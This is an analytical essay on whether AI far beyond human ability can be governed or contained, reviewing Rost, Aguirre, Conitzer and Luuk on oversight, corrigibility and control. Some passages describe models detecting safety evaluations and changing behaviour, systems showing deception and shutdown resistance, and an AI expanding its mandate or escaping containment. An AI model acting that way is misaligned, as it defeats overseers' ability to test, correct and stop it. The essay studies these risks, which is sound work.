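# Whether AI can be governed beyond human-level intelligence, and whether it can be isolated and studied instead

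## What governing and isolating an AI system mean

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, company policies, standards and the institutions that apply them. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* defines the field broadly, to include both local and global arrangements, and lists proposals ranging from licensing and safety practices inside laboratories to temporary or permanent pauses in development. Containment, or isolation, is narrower. It means limiting what an AI system can receive from the outside world, send to it and do in it.

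Governing and isolating an AI system face the same difficulty once the system becomes more capable than the people in charge of it. A regulator who cannot design an aircraft can hire engineers who can, but cannot hire anyone to explain work that no person understands. Some writers conclude that governing such systems must fail. Some of these writers, and others, propose isolating the systems and letting a small authorised group study them.

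### Four tasks, and what each one needs

Governing anything that acts for other people, whether a central bank or a computer program, involves setting rules, observing conduct, judging it and enforcing correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) names monitoring, evaluation and sanctioning as the capacities on which delegated authority depends. Rule-setting has to come before them, since without rules an overseer has nothing to judge conduct against.

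Suppose a model designs computer chips better than any engineer. Its owner forbids it to place orders with a factory, stores every design and message it produces, has engineers search the designs for faults, and keeps a switch that cuts power to its servers. These arrangements cover all four tasks, but they require very different things of the owner.

Cutting the power requires no knowledge of chips, but it does require physical control of the building and a model that cannot get around the person at the switch. Rost similarly considers sanctions the most tractable part of accountability, provided the agent cannot evade them. A very large gap in ability between the AI and humans makes it doubtful that people could prevent such evasion.

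Storing the model's output also depends mostly on access, because whoever owns the servers can record everything that leaves them without understanding any of it. Deciding which of a million records to examine more closely is harder and requires some understanding of the output.

Rules that are equally easy to write can differ in how hard they are to check. A competent guard can check compliance with "send nothing outside this building", but only someone who understands the designs could spot a breach of "put no hidden flaws in the designs".

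Judging depends more on understanding than the other three tasks do, but overseers can often judge the results instead of the reasoning. Rost describes how this works for central banks. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation has met its target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them, without being the bankers' equals in monetary policy. The chip model's owner could likewise build a chip and test it. This approach works where results arrive soon, are easy to see and do little harm if they are bad. It does not help much with a chip that passes every test and then fails five years later under one rare condition.

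When overseers need to understand an AI system's reasoning, two obstacles can stop them. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that they lack the access or tools to examine it, which disclosure or better research might fix. It may also be incomprehensible, meaning that they could not follow it even if they could see all of it. Rost argues that governance assumes cognitive comparability, meaning that the governors and the governed have roughly equal cognitive abilities. This argument depends on incomprehensibility.

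### Why "beyond human level" is not one line

A human-level system can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence far exceeds the best people and human institutions at nearly every intellectual task. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants discussed, uses similar definitions and notes that other authors' definitions are not equivalent.

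Capability asymmetry is the gap in ability between an AI system and those who oversee it, so it changes with the overseer. The gap may be large between the chip model and a small government office, but much smaller between the chip model and a national laboratory that has capable AI tools of its own.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people commonly use for human-level AI, has more than one definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that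 learns new skills less efficiently than a person could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

Astra's results show how uneven current AI ability is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost nobody could solve. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on them with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

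Astra's 62.7% reflects both the levels it completed and the number of actions it took, so it is not the share of games it solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test takes the number of actions the second-best of ten first-time players needed on each level, divides it by the number the AI needed, and squares the result, with a maximum of 1. Later levels carry more weight. A model would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than that player, or if it matched the player on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failed all the others. The score does not distinguish between these two models, which would be very different to oversee.

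The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, ARC Prize reported 99.9% for Astra with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored low on the puzzle games although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. An overseer who tests a model with a less capable harness than its eventual users have will therefore underestimate the gap, possibly by a lot.

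OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers' use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The agents might have succeeded without some of these interventions, and the data end in July, before Astra's public release. Still, OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering, and more of it as tasks grow more complex. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

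These numbers go out of date quickly. In March 2026 every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, with narrower gains on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one of those games, which combined rules in a less familiar way. On 17 November OpenAI launched a successor to Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relays the company's claim that the new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. That is useful to an analyst but well short of what most employers would call reliable.

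OpenAI's risk ratings also differ by field. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives the new Astra's levels as "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. So overseers will probably fall behind in some fields before others. They may already be behind in some kinds of mathematics while still correcting the same system's routine work.

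### Containment and the measures people confuse with it

Containment acts on what a system can do, whatever its abilities or aims. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a definition that makes this fairly exact. He calls an agent's *control* the set of actions that it is both permitted and able to carry out:

C = {a : the system is permitted to do a and able to do a}

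On Luuk's account, an agent that can neither act on the world nor communicate has negligible effect on it, however intelligent and well informed it is. Containment is then the attempt to keep C small. As defined, C excludes forbidden actions that the system could perform, and Luuk treats a break-in as an increase in control when it happens. Containment is concerned with exactly those forbidden but feasible actions, so for this purpose C has to be read mainly as what the system is able to do.

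Four other measures have similar purposes, and the chip model shows how each can hold while the rest fail.

Alignment means giving a system acceptable aims. The *Singapore Consensus* describes it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Suppose the chip model has aims that nobody would object to, but its owner connects it to the internet with no restrictions and poor locks. The model is aligned but not contained, so a thief could copy it and retrain the copy for other ends. Now suppose the model would sabotage every chip if it could, but it runs on machines with no outside connection and no factory ever receives its designs. It is contained, but its aims are still bad. Luuk similarly treats whether a system has the means to do catastrophic harm and whether it uses them as separate conditions.

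A pause means not building the system, or not training it further. If the owner cancels the next version, development is paused even if a million customers keep using the current one without limits. Containing one model does not pause development. In August 2026, OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction changed which models the company worked on, while the total work in the training OpenAI analysed stayed nearly the same.

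Containment keeps a model from affecting people outside, whereas locks, guards and encryption protect the model from theft. The chip model's files could be secure against theft while the model spends all day sending instructions to customers' machines. An employee could also walk out with a copy of a model that has never sent an unauthorised message, in which case the original would still be contained but the copy would not.

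Restricted release is real use by selected customers or staff. Google, for example, offered its model Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Restricted release limits who can misuse a system, but it is weaker than containment because it does little to limit the effects of the system's work once those people use it. If only twenty chip companies may use the imagined model, its designs still end up in phones and hospitals everywhere. Restricted study is stricter because a small authorised group does research on a contained system, and nobody puts it to general use.

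### Two claims that pull against each other

The dispute is over two claims. The failure claim is that governance stops working above some capability gap. The isolation claim is that a system beyond that gap should be contained, with only restricted study allowed.

Rost makes a careful version of the claim that governance fails. His main case is an AI system with a limited constitutional role in governing people, and he extends the reasoning to overseers of any AI whose abilities grow faster than the tools for interpreting it. He calls an asymmetry "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently well enough to keep the usual mechanisms working, and he does not put a number on it. That definition makes it almost a truism that governance fails under radical asymmetry. The open questions are whether real systems will reach such a gap, in which fields, and whether overseers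 who can no longer judge a system also lose the ability to do the other three tasks. Luuk would dispute that they do, since he holds that the main way to keep a system safe, at any level of capability, is to restrict what it can do and what it can know.

Isolation is a form of governance, though it may seem like an alternative to anyone who accepts the failure claim. Someone has to set the rule that the chip model may not contact the outside world, watch the few channels that remain, judge whether the seal has held and whether a given design is safe to pass on, and shut the machine down if something goes wrong. If a large enough gap makes people fail at all four tasks, isolation will fail too.

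A person can consistently claim that governance fails beyond human-level intelligence and that isolation still works, if they limit the first claim to governance that relies on understanding the system. Governance that relies on control over the system's surroundings would still work. I think most defenders of isolation need roughly this position.

Studying an isolated model still requires judgement, though. Researchers learn from the chip model only by looking at what it produces, and someone must then decide whether a design that nobody fully understands is safe to build. The owner could avoid judging the designs altogether only by never letting anyone act on them, which would give up most of the reason for building the model. And if locks, records and switches can contain a sealed model however capable it is, a critic can fairly ask why similar measures could not govern a model in limited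 use.

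## The argument that people cannot govern what they cannot judge

Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, bases the failure claim on political theory. He argues that three well-known accounts of what makes power over people acceptable all assume that overseers can evaluate the powerful party for themselves. He thinks theorists have not examined this assumption because it has always held for ministers, judges and central bankers, who have all been human so far.

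### Three safeguards that depend on one ability

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who hold power must therefore give citizens reasons they can assess, which Rawls called public reason. If an AI system running a country's pensions cut a payment for good reasons that no citizen could follow, nobody could judge whether those reasons were acceptable. On Rawls's account, the decision would lack legitimacy even if it was correct.

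Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, divides accountability into three parts. Outsiders must be able to see what an agent does, a competent body must be able to make the agent explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, where nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's life. A master who never mistreats his servants still dominates them, because he could mistreat them whenever he liked. People escape domination only if they can effectively contest what the powerful party does, which requires them to recognise when a decision is arbitrary.

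Put together, Rost's argument runs like this:

1. Legitimacy requires citizens who can assess the reasons for a decision.
2. Accountability requires an outside body that can assess the agent's conduct and explanations.
3. Freedom from domination requires people who can tell when to contest a decision.
4. All of these are uses of one capacity, which is the capacity to evaluate the agent independently.
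5. Across a radical capability gap, people lose that capacity.
6. So the safeguards fail together.

Rawls, Bovens and Pettit supply the first three premises. Rost adds the claim that a single capacity underlies all of them, which changes how a wide gap would affect oversight.

The safeguards on the central banks described earlier can fail one at a time. A bank that explains its reasoning badly may still have to answer to a committee, and if its answers are poor, the government can appoint someone else. Rost argues that an AI far beyond its overseers would weaken all these safeguards at once. Overseers might see the outcome but be unable to trace its cause, they might not follow the explanation, and they would have no staff to replace, because the AI is not a person.

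A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared dependence matters. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each catches 80% of the faults in decisions that overseers can evaluate and none of the faults in decisions that they cannot. If overseers can evaluate a share q of all decisions, the share of faults that gets past all three is

(1 − q) + q × 0.2³ = 1 − 0.992q

With q = 1, fewer than 1% of faults get past all three safeguards. With q = 0.5, each safeguard catches 40% of faults overall, but 50.4% get past all three. If the safeguards each caught 40% independently of one another, only 0.6³, or 21.6%, would get through. Adding a fourth independent safeguard would reduce that 21.6% to 13%. But if the fourth shared the same dependence as the others, it would reduce the 50.4% only to 50.1%, so another committee or audit would catch almost no additional faults.

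### Six requirements and three kinds of failure

Rost adds three requirements to legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. He applies all six to existing institutions and then to a hypothetical superintelligent one.

| Requirement | What it means | Existing case | Kind of failure across a radical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Sentencing software | Needs new theory |
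| Accountability | The agent acts visibly, answers to a competent body and faces consequences | Central banks | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the agent or shut it down | Roman dictators | Contingent, though open to dispute |
| Non-domination | People can contest the agent's power | European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that works | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Design might solve it |
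| Institutional resilience | A failure in one place stays limited | Financial regulation after 2008 | Design might solve it |

A contingent failure comes from the present state of technology, and research could remove it. The failure of accountability counts as contingent because better tools for reading a model's internal workings would restore part of it, although Rost admits that this label may understate the problem if all the parts of accountability fail together. Other failures would appear in any version of the arrangement, but better institutions might fix them. For instance, giving one AI all the authority creates a single point of failure, which several AIs that check one another might remove. Rost's hardest category covers cases where nobody can yet say what success would mean. Pettit's theory, for example, does not explain how people could contest the decisions of an agent that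 permanently outperforms them, because Pettit never had reason to consider that question.

The subsidiarity problem is unusual because it grows as the AI performs better. Legislatures that see the AI do well in one policy field may hand it another. In an emergency, it may exceed its mandate and succeed, which makes later approval likely. Boundaries between policy fields are vague, so an AI that finds connections between them has grounds for expanding its role. All of this can happen even if people can understand the AI's reasoning and it has no bad intentions.

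The corrigibility problem, how to get a superintelligent system to accept correction, is more puzzling. Rome's Senate could give a dictator full power for up to six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis as dictator and resigned within sixteen days, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him for staying. Rost sees three ways a superintelligent system might accept correction. It might value accepting limits, but that restates the alignment problem. Its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this at the relevant level of ability. Or it might lack the ability to resist, which he thinks contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might conclude on its own that it governs better if people trust it.

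Rost too quickly dismisses the idea that the system might be unable to resist. A system could outthink everyone and still have no physical means of stopping someone from cutting its power. Rost's system holds public office, so it has influence over people and institutions from the start, while a contained system might have very little.

Rost's standard is also strict because it treats all six requirements as necessary. An arrangement that fails even one is inadequate, yet he grants that existing independent institutions do not meet all six perfectly. Critics of the European Union, whose argument he follows, find some domination there despite its courts, vetoes and elected parliament. An AI authority that failed his test would therefore fall short of a demanding ideal, but people might still have a good deal of influence over it.

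### Opaque reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

The conclusion that legitimacy needs new theory depends on the difference between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided they were warned about its limits. The program was opaque because its developer treated the method as a trade secret, so the court could not examine it. An order to disclose the method would have ended the opacity, since anyone with statistical training could then have examined it. Researchers later found that the program predicted little or no better than untrained volunteers.

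A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to follow, but a diligent reader can do it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Rost expects that even this reader could not follow a superintelligent authority's reasoning, because the authority's advantage would come from mental operations that people cannot perform. If people limited it to reasoning they could follow, it would lose that advantage.

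This step is the weakest in the argument, because a system can outperform people without thinking in ways they cannot understand. An AI might read every customs declaration in Europe overnight and uncover a smuggling network. No inspector could match it, but an inspector could check the dozen declarations that connect the smugglers. Its advantage is speed and memory. Some advantages will be of this kind and others may not be, and nobody knows the proportions. Rost accepts that if the reasoning turns out to be merely opaque, the legitimacy failure moves into the contingent class, and research might fix it.

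People might also judge an AI by its results instead of its reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and on this view citizens need only assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority but sees two obstacles. The AI's actions may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it, and it may be able to shape the statistics people use to assess it. Someone must then judge whether those statistics still measure what people care about, and the AI may be the only one able to do so.

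That regress is less worrying for results that people experience directly. Citizens do not need great intelligence to know that they are hungry or that the police have arrested their neighbours. They would find it harder to tell whether the AI was responsible, and they might discover slow or hidden harm too late to reverse it.

### From an AI that rules to an AI that people regulate

In *Cognitive Comparability*, Rost examines an AI that holds authority, for example to check whether states comply with a treaty. Human governments keep every power they have not expressly handed over. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on the AI being hostile.

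Most AI governance concerns systems that hold no public office. The chip-designing model described earlier gives no orders, so nobody needs to accept its reasons as binding, and public reason applies instead to the officials who regulate it. Similarly, if anyone dominates the public in that example, it is the model's owner. The argument about accountability applies much better to such systems, because a regulator does have to evaluate what the model produces.

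The two situations can merge. The Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS to inform sentences but not to determine them. Rost points out that this distinction holds only while judges can exercise independent judgement. An official who cannot evaluate an AI's advice, and who gets into trouble for ignoring it, will probably follow it every time, which gives the AI authority that no constitution gave it.

Rost (2026) turns to regulated AI in a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He asks the same six questions of six existing arrangements and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The cases run from American sentencing software to the safety promises of leading AI companies, in rough order of the capability gap between the systems and their overseers. Those in between include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical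 devices with AI by early 2025, the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release. He covers the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only because people often propose them as a pattern for AI.

| Requirement | Sentencing software | FDA | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Companies' voluntary commitments |
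|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
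| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Without the nuclear case, the arrangements have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, in order of capability gap. Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, while corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on how well the institution is designed. He reasons that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system's internal architecture. Accountability depends partly on understanding, because a forum must understand an agent's conduct to question it but needs only power to punish it.

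This softens his original argument. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that sanctions decay along with the other parts of accountability because all of them depend on independent evaluation. If people can switch a system off without evaluating it, they keep one blunt safeguard even when they cannot tell its good decisions from its bad ones. They can still stop everything, but they do not know when they should.

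Rost acknowledges limits in the companion paper. The person who devised the framework also made all 36 ratings alone. Ordering the cases by capability gap also comes close to ordering them by institutional strength. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and can recall products, whereas the companies' commitments date from 2023 and nobody can enforce them. Rost says that six cases cannot separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

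The pattern is fragile. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show no clear trend. Rost also marks two of the EU ratings, on subsidiarity and resilience, as borderline between adequate and strained. If another rater lowered both, the EU's count would rise to 5, above the British institute's 4, and the small rise at the end would disappear.

More fundamentally, the poor ratings on legitimacy and non-domination come from facts about institutions, so they are weak evidence about minds that people cannot follow. The voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy because no democratic body authorised them, and on non-domination because companies revise them alone. The British institute rates poorly because a minister created it without legislation and companies can withdraw their cooperation. A firm that sold a simple but dangerous chemical under rules it wrote itself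 would get much the same ratings. These are good reasons to want stronger institutions, but they give little indication of whether stronger institutions would fail too.

Two of Rost's observations do concern capability. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the engineers who run it, but nobody can count an AI system's abilities. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

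The other observation concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Rost cites research in which leading models detected safety evaluations with close to 80% accuracy, and reports that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. Full access to such a model's files may not reveal how it will behave once testing stops.

He builds on this to classify opacity into six kinds. Secrecy is the simplest, and disclosure cures it. A regulator may also have more devices than its staff can review, or a standards body may turn a word like "fairness" into technical specifications that no voter approved. A method of checking may have no counterpart in AI, as with the centrifuges. He calls the last two kinds adversarial, where the system responds to being examined, and self-referential, where a company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. He draws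 his main boundary before these two, because disclosure does not work once the party being examined can adapt to the examination or control it. The boundary is not clean, because he also says that disclosure would not cure the missing counterpart to centrifuges, which falls on the other side.

Rost derives a testable prediction from this. A very capable system that does not adapt to oversight, such as a climate model or a program that predicts protein shapes, should remain governable through disclosure. A moderately capable system that behaves strategically should be harder to govern. If he is right, a system's ability matters less for governance than whether it adapts to oversight.

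### Whether the test decides the answer in advance

A critic could say that this argument is circular. The six requirements come from democratic theory, which values reasons that people can understand and power that people can contest, so anything that people cannot understand will fail the requirements by definition. Rost raises this objection and gives two replies.

He first argues that the requirements produce varied results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged test would fail everything. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. The ratings in the companion paper also vary. But this does not answer the objection, because a test that demands comprehensible reasoning can give varied results for human institutions, all of which people can comprehend, and still be certain to fail an AI that they cannot.

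The second reply is better, though it concedes something. For each failure, Rost asks whether the fault lies with the AI authority or with the theory. On public reason, he concludes that the theory tacitly depended on comparable minds. That finding is useful, but it is mostly about political theory. Whether real overseers will lose the ability to judge real systems is an empirical question that analysing Rawls cannot settle.

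### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. His *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control by five properties: people can comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that writers often confuse oversight with control, and they describe control as something people exercise in advance or in real time. Of Aguirre's five properties, only comprehension is purely a matter of judging. The other four are powers to act, but some are of little use without judgement. Someone who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one can override every decision or choose at random which to override.

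Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not have this kind of control over superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, and people would lose whatever restrictions they started with because their opponent would be faster, more strategic and more capable. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, companies and states that are racing each other and under economic pressure to delegate will undermine whatever controls exist. He also draws on theoretical results from control theory and computer science, though how they bear on containment is a separate question.

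His analogy for the second argument is a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 the rate of the company, so one hour for the executive is 50 hours for the staff. An eight-hour night is 8 × 50 = 400 company hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If the executive checks on the company once a week, each check has to cover 168 × 50 = 8,400 company hours, or 350 days.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, continues the story in *Import AI 435* (2025). In his retelling, the staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for every signature, so they develop ways around the executive and gradually take over the real decisions. Clark finds this quite persuasive. Nobody has to rebel for this to happen, and the executive may keep the title and the office throughout.

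Suppose the staff send up 1,000 decisions in each company working day, and the executive can consider one a minute for eight hours, or 480 in total. At equal speed, the executive reviews 48% of them. If the company runs s times faster than the executive, the share falls to 48% divided by s, which is 9.6% at five times the speed and just under 1% at fifty times. The calculation assumes the staff are no cleverer than the executive, so speed and volume alone are enough to reduce the executive's oversight.

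The executive could remedy this with a standing order that forbids certain acts, such as selling a factory, without a signature. In those matters the company would have to move at the executive's pace. Neither intelligence nor speed makes such an order impossible, but it costs money, and a rival company that does not wait will reach every deal sooner. So if the system is aligned, this argument depends heavily on the argument about competition, since people would lose control largely because they would not accept the expense and delay of keeping it.

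A standing order may not be enough to control a system that tries to escape, so Aguirre needs his adversarial argument for that case. He cites current systems that have shown deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, which supports his premise that conflict can arise. His further claim that people lose the conflict regardless of the restrictions they begin with does not follow, because the outcome also depends on what the system can physically do.

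Aguirre allows that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, whose designers prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. Developers would have to take extreme care, expand the systems' abilities gradually, and almost completely reverse present priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) likewise limits his conclusion to the current path of development. His conclusion is therefore a forecast about how people will build AI, and different choices could make it false.

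### Ants writing rules for people

A government might respond by writing better rules in advance. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, asks whether people could write the right ones. He sets aside whether a superintelligent system would obey. He imagines that ants once had the chance to align humans with the ants' wishes, and he writes seven short fictional memoirs of humans who live under different versions of the arrangement.

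In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, jobs that ants could have specified. They never study disease, and when the colonies begin to die, they carry on as before. In the second case, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and the humans could not explain the farms to them afterwards.

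The next three memoirs describe humans who are free to learn but not to use everything they learn. One group identifies a fungus that is killing the ants but goes on building bridges. Another is allowed only to give information. It can tell the ants where food is, but it cannot explain infection to them because no ant can understand the idea. A third is allowed to act only in ways that an ant would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the nest. It is not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

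The last two allow much more. In one, humans may change anything except the anthill and the ants' surroundings, and they fill other planets with laboratories to defend the ants, which never leave Earth. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, and its engineers end up accelerating ants to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is an answer to what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

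How far this undermines governance depends on what people want from their rules. If they want the full benefit of superintelligence on their own terms, the memoirs are discouraging. But under the restrictive rules, the humans do not harm the ants, which die of a fungus that would have killed them anyway. A weaker party may be able to set limits in its own terms and keep a stronger one within them, though it would give up most of the help it could have had. Conitzer acknowledges that people might settle for this. The rule that permits only information is also fairly close to what defenders of restricted study propose.

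Even restrictive rules have gaps. Conitzer notes that humans who are allowed to redirect ants could steer them towards an anteater, then collect the reward for killing the anteater. Ants also cannot forbid anteater farms if they have no concept of a farm. A rule that lists the few permitted acts works better than one that lists forbidden harms, because a list of harms will miss those its writers could not imagine.

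The analogy may also exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligence would not go very far beyond human intelligence, so people could still contribute usefully to decisions with much effort and help. He doubts it, and cites quantum physics as a sign that some things are near the limit of human comprehension, because a century of work has brought little intuitive understanding of it. But the example supports that possibility at least as well as it supports his doubt, since physicists who lack an intuition for quantum mechanics still calculate with it, test it and notice when a calculation is wrong. People, unlike ants, can apparently judge a good deal that they do not intuitively grasp.

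He finds it more realistic that AI would far surpass people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but remain inferior in others. Such a system could be extremely dangerous, but people could still understand much of what it was doing and write sensible rules for it. This scenario also fits the uneven abilities of current models better than the comparison with ants does.

### Whether the limit falls at human level

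For a system without public office, the argument rests mostly on two premises. The first, that many safeguards all depend on independent evaluation, seems right. The second is that people would lose the ability to evaluate independently, and its strong form requires more than Rost establishes. Even if nobody could follow the system's reasoning, people might still be able to check its results. The strong form holds only if they also can't judge the results in time, or can't tell good results from ones that only look good. This is plausible for a chip with a rare hidden flaw but implausible for a proof that a mathematician can verify line by line.

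The arguments do not place the limit at human level. Rost's argument begins to apply somewhere above it. A human-level system reasons about as well as a skilled person, and if it also reasons in a similar way, it keeps the comparability that Rost considers essential. He says the change from a bounded to a radical gap has no sharp threshold. Aguirre's argument about speed can apply to a merely human-level system that runs fast enough or in enough copies, because the slow executive can lose control even to a company of ordinary people.

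*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as how well people can set and achieve goals, and concludes that individuals and groups can lose degrees of it to AI far below superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that, under this broad definition, such loss has existed for a long time. The definition would probably cover a family that cannot get a benefit because of a faulty computer system. The paper is therefore good evidence that control comes in degrees, though it does little to support a special limit.

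In *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes closing the gates to AGI, Aguirre (2023) comes closer to setting a threshold. He defines full AGI as the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy at or above the highest human level, and thinks this combination is what would allow machines to replace people wholesale. But each of the three can increase separately and by degrees, and people can decline to give autonomy to a system that has the other two.

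The calculations are also consistent with a gradual decline. In the three-safeguard example, the share of undetected faults rises linearly as overseers lose the ability to evaluate decisions, even though all the safeguards weaken together. In the executive example, the share of decisions reviewed shrinks smoothly as the company speeds up. Experiments that measure oversight across a capability gap can show how steep the decline is for particular tasks, and the steepness will differ between fields.

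Two things could make the decline abrupt in practice. If a model learns to recognise tests in general, many different evaluations could lose their value at about the same time, including past ones that overseers were still relying on. Aguirre also expects the move from AGI to superintelligence to be much faster than people commonly assume, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. A decline that is smooth relative to capability could then happen within months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

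## The argument that less intelligent institutions can still govern

People who think governance can survive a large capability gap reply to Rost and Aguirre that governing depends more on controlling what the other party can do than on matching its intelligence. They can point to judges who decide medical negligence cases without being able to perform surgery, and to company boards that dismiss engineers whose work they could not do. Some add that people can check a few important decisions instead of every action, or that weaker AI systems can help people judge stronger ones.

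### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The fullest version of the claim about control comes from Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu. He gives an agent three scores between 0 and 1 for a particular field and goal. Intelligence (I) is how well the agent picks out hypotheses that will pass a test, given a fixed body of knowledge and a fixed computing budget. Knowledge (K) is how much of the usable information for the task the agent already has. Control (C) measures the actions open to it. He then divides the agent's competence, meaning its impact on the world, into three parts:

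competence = IKC + KC + C

IKC is the impact of discovering something new and acting on it, which takes all three. KC is the impact of following a known procedure, such as a recipe or a checklist, and takes little intelligence. C alone is the impact of raw power. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

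Suppose a superintelligent agent knows everything relevant but can do very little, so that I = 1, K = 1 and C = 0.1. Its competence is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. An ignorant heir with I = 0, K = 0 and C = 1 scores 1.

These results come from Luuk's choice of formula, which makes his position clear but is not evidence for it. Control appears in all three terms and intelligence in only one, so a small increase in control always raises competence at least as much as an equal increase in intelligence. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device and does not claim to have measured it. He multiplies the scores because that is the simplest way to get zero impact from discovery when knowledge or control is missing.

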